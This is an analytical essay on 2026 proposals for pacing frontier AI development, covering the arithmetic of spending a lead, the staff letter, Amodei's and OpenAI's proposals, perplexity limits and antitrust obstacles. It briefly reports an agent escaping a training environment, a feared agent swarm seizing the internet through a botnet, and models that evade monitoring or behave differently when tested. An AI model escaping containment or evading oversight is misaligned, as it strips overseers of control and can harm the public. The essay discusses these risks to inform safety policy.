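To get safety promises from China, the leader also has to offer something in return. China most obviously wants chips, but the Carnegie Endowment argues that the US should reject any exchange of chips for safety promises. It may be right, because China could easily break its promises after receiving chips that the US would struggle to take back. But refusing the exchange means the US can't bargain with one of its main advantages, and a longer lead wouldn't give it anything more to trade, even though it would have more to withhold.

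## Can a lead be spent on going slower?

A leader can slow down while it is still in front and use the time for safety work, without needing China's agreement. In 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both supported something like this, and by early December their chief scientists were arguing about how to measure it. How much the leader gives up by slowing down depends mostly on what its followers do in the meantime.

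### The cost of a pause

Suppose a leader is 8 months ahead and pauses for 6. If the followers continue at full speed, they make up 6 months and the leader keeps a 2-month lead. If they slow to half speed, they make up only 3 months and the leader keeps a 5-month lead.

The same sum works for slowing down without stopping. Call the ordinary pace of progress 1, and let the leader move at speed s and the followers at speed f for D months. A lead of L months, counted at the ordinary pace, then becomes

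L − D(f − s).

A year at half speed uses up as much of the lead as a six-month pause if the followers keep going at full speed, but none of it if they slow to half speed too. They might slow down because there is less to copy or because they can't get enough chips. The second possibility is one reason to combine export controls with a slowdown, as Amodei does. If controls halved the followers' speed, American companies could pause for twice as long and lose the same amount of their lead.

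When AI speeds up AI research, a leader gives up more by pausing. If such AI doubles the followers' speed, an 8-month lead covers only a 4-month pause. If instead only the leader has it, and it triples the leader's speed, six months of continued work would extend the lead from 8 months to 20, while a six-month pause would cut it to 2. The leader would give up three months of progress for each month it paused.

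In that last case, however, the leader could give up the gain, hold itself to the ordinary pace, and still be 8 months ahead at the end. A limit on how far AI may accelerate research would therefore slow the leader while using up much less of its lead than a pause would, as long as no follower has equally useful AI and ignores the limit.

### The staff letter

In June 2026 Anthropic published an article on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Scientific American reported that the company had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on the treaties limiting intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The leading laboratories would have to take part and give credible evidence that they had slowed down, but the company gave few specifics. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told the magazine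 that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

On July 28, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the US government to back international work on technical and governance methods for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) named Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, among the signatories. Willison gives a later count of 1,324.

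The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, which is much less than asking for a slowdown. OpenAI's support was similarly conditional. It said the world would need to pace AI if progress became fast enough. Mowshowitz, who includes OpenAI's statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the letter should ideally be uncontroversial. He argued that companies and governments that don't lay the groundwork will be unable to coordinate when they need to, or will have to use much worse methods. This seems right, since nobody could set up international inspections in the middle of an emergency. But because the letter was conditional, an executive could sign it without changing any of the company's plans.

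The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws soon asked for more. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in early September, they called on the laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing framework and keep it until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities.

### Amodei's three steps

In his September 12 essay, Amodei went further than the staff letter and said the time to slow down had come. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars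 in damage.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.
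3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

He defined pacing as companies taking enough time to make their models safe and outsiders confirming that they had. It doesn't mean halting training. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman responded similarly, supporting independent auditors and shared standards while saying that pacing didn't mean stopping innovation.

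Altman and Amodei had both opposed stopping in 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that preventing superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. Amodei objected to a pause at that time, saying the models were too primitive to learn from. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

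That is a fair point about alignment research, but governments could have used the time to write laws and work out how to inspect data centres without waiting for stronger models. By the arithmetic above, a delay would also have sacrificed the least progress in 2023, before AI was doing much of the research. Anyone who waits until models are worth studying has to give up more progress for the same delay.

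Amodei also thought a coordinated slowdown would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. It's plausible that companies would keep their commercial advantage if all the American ones slowed down together. But America would keep its lead only if Chinese companies slowed down as much as American ones, either by agreement or because they lacked chips and models to copy.

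### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and reports that the White House was considering whether to give the terms legal force.

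Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". This is a little harsh, because outside audits can find things a company would prefer to overlook, and Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But none of the reported terms limits how fast a company may go, which is unsurprising given that Trump had rejected a slowdown two weeks earlier.

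### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei published a second essay on November 30. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, links it to the Democrats' coming control of Congress, where AI legislation had largely stalled. Amodei proposed a law built on five principles:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
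- pacing the frontier

States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for negligence. Mowshowitz, who quotes these passages, strongly agreed with both. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked for roughly the opposite, offering voluntary testing in return for exemption from state laws and protection from liability.

The speed limit is the most novel of the five. Under Amodei's idea, as described in the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a developer that finishes training a new model would wait for some time before using internal models capable of advancing the frontier to build stronger AI.

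Suppose AI could build its own successor in one month. Without a limit, there could be 12 generations in a year, each working faster than the last. A three-month wait after each one would limit that to three and give staff time to study each model before it helped design the next. These numbers are invented, but they show why such a rule matters more as research speeds up. It would hardly affect a company that took a year to build each model. It would also be the kind of slowdown described above that sacrifices less, since the leader would mostly give up extra speed.

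Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz accepts this. The argument is easier to defend for waits of a few weeks than for a slowdown of a year or two, the amount of time that Amodei suggested in his September essay could greatly reduce the risk.

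### OpenAI's limits and perplexity

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman wrote that people should keep building AI and limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles: the limits should evolve, and passing each successive threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

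To measure progress towards a limit, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. If it gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. A developer can measure it on text the model hasn't seen, and it can still show improvement when models already answer nearly every question on a benchmark.

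On November 22, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for making perplexity a shared metric and published OpenAI's figures as a start. He acknowledged that the figures showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), welcomed the disclosure and called perplexity a natural metric for many possible pacing schemes.

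The published figures also show how such a limit could fail. By Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed the first reasoning models.

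The proposal's principle is that a company should stop at a threshold until it has adequate safeguards, so Downes was unfair to the principle in thinking it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first threshold should be, so no company would have to stop yet.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He then gave three reasons why pretraining loss is an inadequate basis for a limit.

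The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Kaplan compared four OpenAI models, whose scores come from 凤凰网 and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point for comparison | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |

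A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second reason is that developers could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Even honest developers' loss figures are hard to compare because, as Mowshowitz points out, they depend on the training data and on how each company divides text into tokens. A limit might therefore work better within one company's series of models than across companies.

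The third concerns what developers would do instead. If a limit applied only to pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which models earn rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds that developers could use the time at the limit to find better training methods. They might then advance suddenly as soon as the limit was lifted.

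Kaplan would also track a model's abilities after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are more directly related to the dangers but harder to measure, especially if a model behaves differently when tested. Pachocki had suggested using loss together with other measurements, so the two proposals are more alike than they seem from the argument about perplexity.

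Measuring computing power instead wouldn't solve the problem. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That was the threshold in California's SB 1047, so a 2024 law that relied on it could have missed some of the most capable models of 2026.

### Admitting evaluators and slowing down

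None of the main proposals obliges anyone to go slower:

| Proposal | What it binds anyone to do | Treatment of China |
|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, July | Nothing | Asks for an international effort |
| Amodei, September | Anthropic promises to admit evaluators | Seeks coordination that governments can verify; keeps export controls |
| White House accord, September | Six companies promise controls, audits and board oversight, voluntarily | Covers American companies only |
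| Amodei, November | Nothing unless Congress acts; Anthropic reports first voluntary steps | Supports talks, along with three bills to restrain China |
| OpenAI, November | Nothing yet; no first limit, inspector or penalty | Wants every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment |

The companies have acted on their clearest promises, which concern evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

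An evaluator can tell the world that a company is going too fast, but can't make it stop. Giving evaluators access is still worthwhile before any agreement to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to keep to a common pace if they can hide new models for a while. An evaluator inside the company makes hiding them more difficult. Amodei calls evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, but that commitment has to be made first.

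By early December there was no sign that AI progress as a whole had slowed. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's figures should make people more confident that it was accelerating. They show a huge improvement in prediction from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further one in the company's next internal model. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text was small. But Amodei had concluded for other reasons that progress was accelerating, and according to Lorica, Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

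Some companies did hold back for a time. Besides its August pause, OpenAI reports that it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying this came "at a real competitive cost". Fast progress also doesn't prove that companies aren't pacing themselves, since Amodei had warned that progress would still seem fast if they did. But without an agreed estimate of how fast progress would otherwise have been, a company could claim credit for a slowdown that never happened.

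### When is a lead long enough?

A leader can always find a reason to save its lead for later. Suppose it wants to keep at least m months in reserve. It can then pause for

(L − m) / f months.

If a leader is 5 months ahead and wants to stay at least 2 months ahead, it can pause for 3 months while its followers continue at full speed. If it wants to stay 5 months ahead, it can't pause at all. People who expect AI to decide which country dominates the world will want to keep a very large lead, and they will want a larger one as research accelerates, which is also when models become more dangerous. Anthropic has promised to delay models while it has a "significant" lead, but it could avoid delaying them by counting only a very large lead as significant.

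OpenAI's pauses offer some evidence that a company can slow down even with a small lead. It paused when it was only months ahead of China and perhaps not ahead of Anthropic at all. But it did so after an accident, and for weeks rather than months. A leader that waits for accidents before slowing down is relying on the first serious one being survivable.

A better answer is to decide in advance which model capabilities would require a company to stop. Under OpenAI's second principle, a company would have to stop at a threshold whether it was two months ahead or twenty, though stopping would hurt less with a longer lead. Amodei's position is less firm, because he also holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If the lead ran out before the safety work was finished, that limit would conflict with stopping at a threshold, and the companies would need to have settled beforehand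 which came first.

### Slowing down alone

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that leading figures in AI increasingly agreed that progress might soon require a slowdown, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI argues for shared limits on the same grounds. A company that falls behind may lose customers and researchers, and with them its influence over how others build AI. It might also be less able to do useful safety research, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause.

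This is a serious objection to a long pause by one company, but a weaker one to a short pause. OpenAI stopped work twice and cancelled a model in the autumn, and still had a frontier model on sale in November. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can raise others' standards without being in first place. More than a thousand people at the leading companies signed the staff letter, so a company that slowed down might find it easier to keep some of its best researchers.

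Gan's model also suggests that slowing down alone does some good, though much less than a common rule would.

### Whose interest would coordination serve?

A pause would be less comfortable for the leader than the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) implies. The post called Anthropic's June suggestion "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars coming in, since the revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. Some revenue would continue, but Anthropic would also keep owing more than $2 billion a month for computing power, by Dubach's figures, while older models gradually lost customers to cheaper ones.

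Whether coordination protects the leaders depends on its form. Under a common speed limit, f equals s and every company keeps its place for as long as the rule lasts. Under a ceiling on capability, the leader reaches the limit first and has to wait while its rivals catch up and compete on price. OpenAI's thresholds would therefore be worse for the leaders' profits than a uniform limit on the rate of progress. Amodei's waiting period would fall mainly on the leaders, because their models are the ones good enough to improve AI.

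The ceiling has the opposite weakness with China. If Chinese companies aren't bound by it, they too catch up while American companies wait, and they don't have to stop at the ceiling.

Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. American courts normally treat an agreement among competitors to restrict what they produce as illegal, and good intentions don't necessarily make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding by its members would endanger public safety. Anyone suing AI companies for agreeing to delay their models would probably cite that case.

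Pachocki's plan might reduce the risk, because each company would adopt the limits individually, but a court could still decide that matching announcements amounted to an agreement. The waiver Amodei requested in September would protect the companies, but it would also make it easier to coordinate on things other than safety. A law that sets the pace directly seems cleaner, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal, and the rule would also cover those that didn't want to slow down.

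### Would the time be well spent?

More fundamentally, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei seems to assume, without really arguing for it, that good execution and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but he doesn't think the same approach will be enough for superintelligence. If he is right, a company could spend its whole lead improving methods that would not be enough.

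Amodei would presumably reply that current models are what researchers need to find out. He calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people don't. This is a good argument for taking more time, even for someone who shares Mowshowitz's doubts, because researchers are more likely to discover that a method fails with a year to test it than with a month.

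This argument gives less support for resuming development when the time is up. A slowdown that ends on a fixed date, or when rivals catch up, may end before the research has succeeded. OpenAI's thresholds would avoid this if the company had to show someone outside it that its safeguards were adequate. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. But Anthropic would first have to notice the danger, and METR wasn't confident in October that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.
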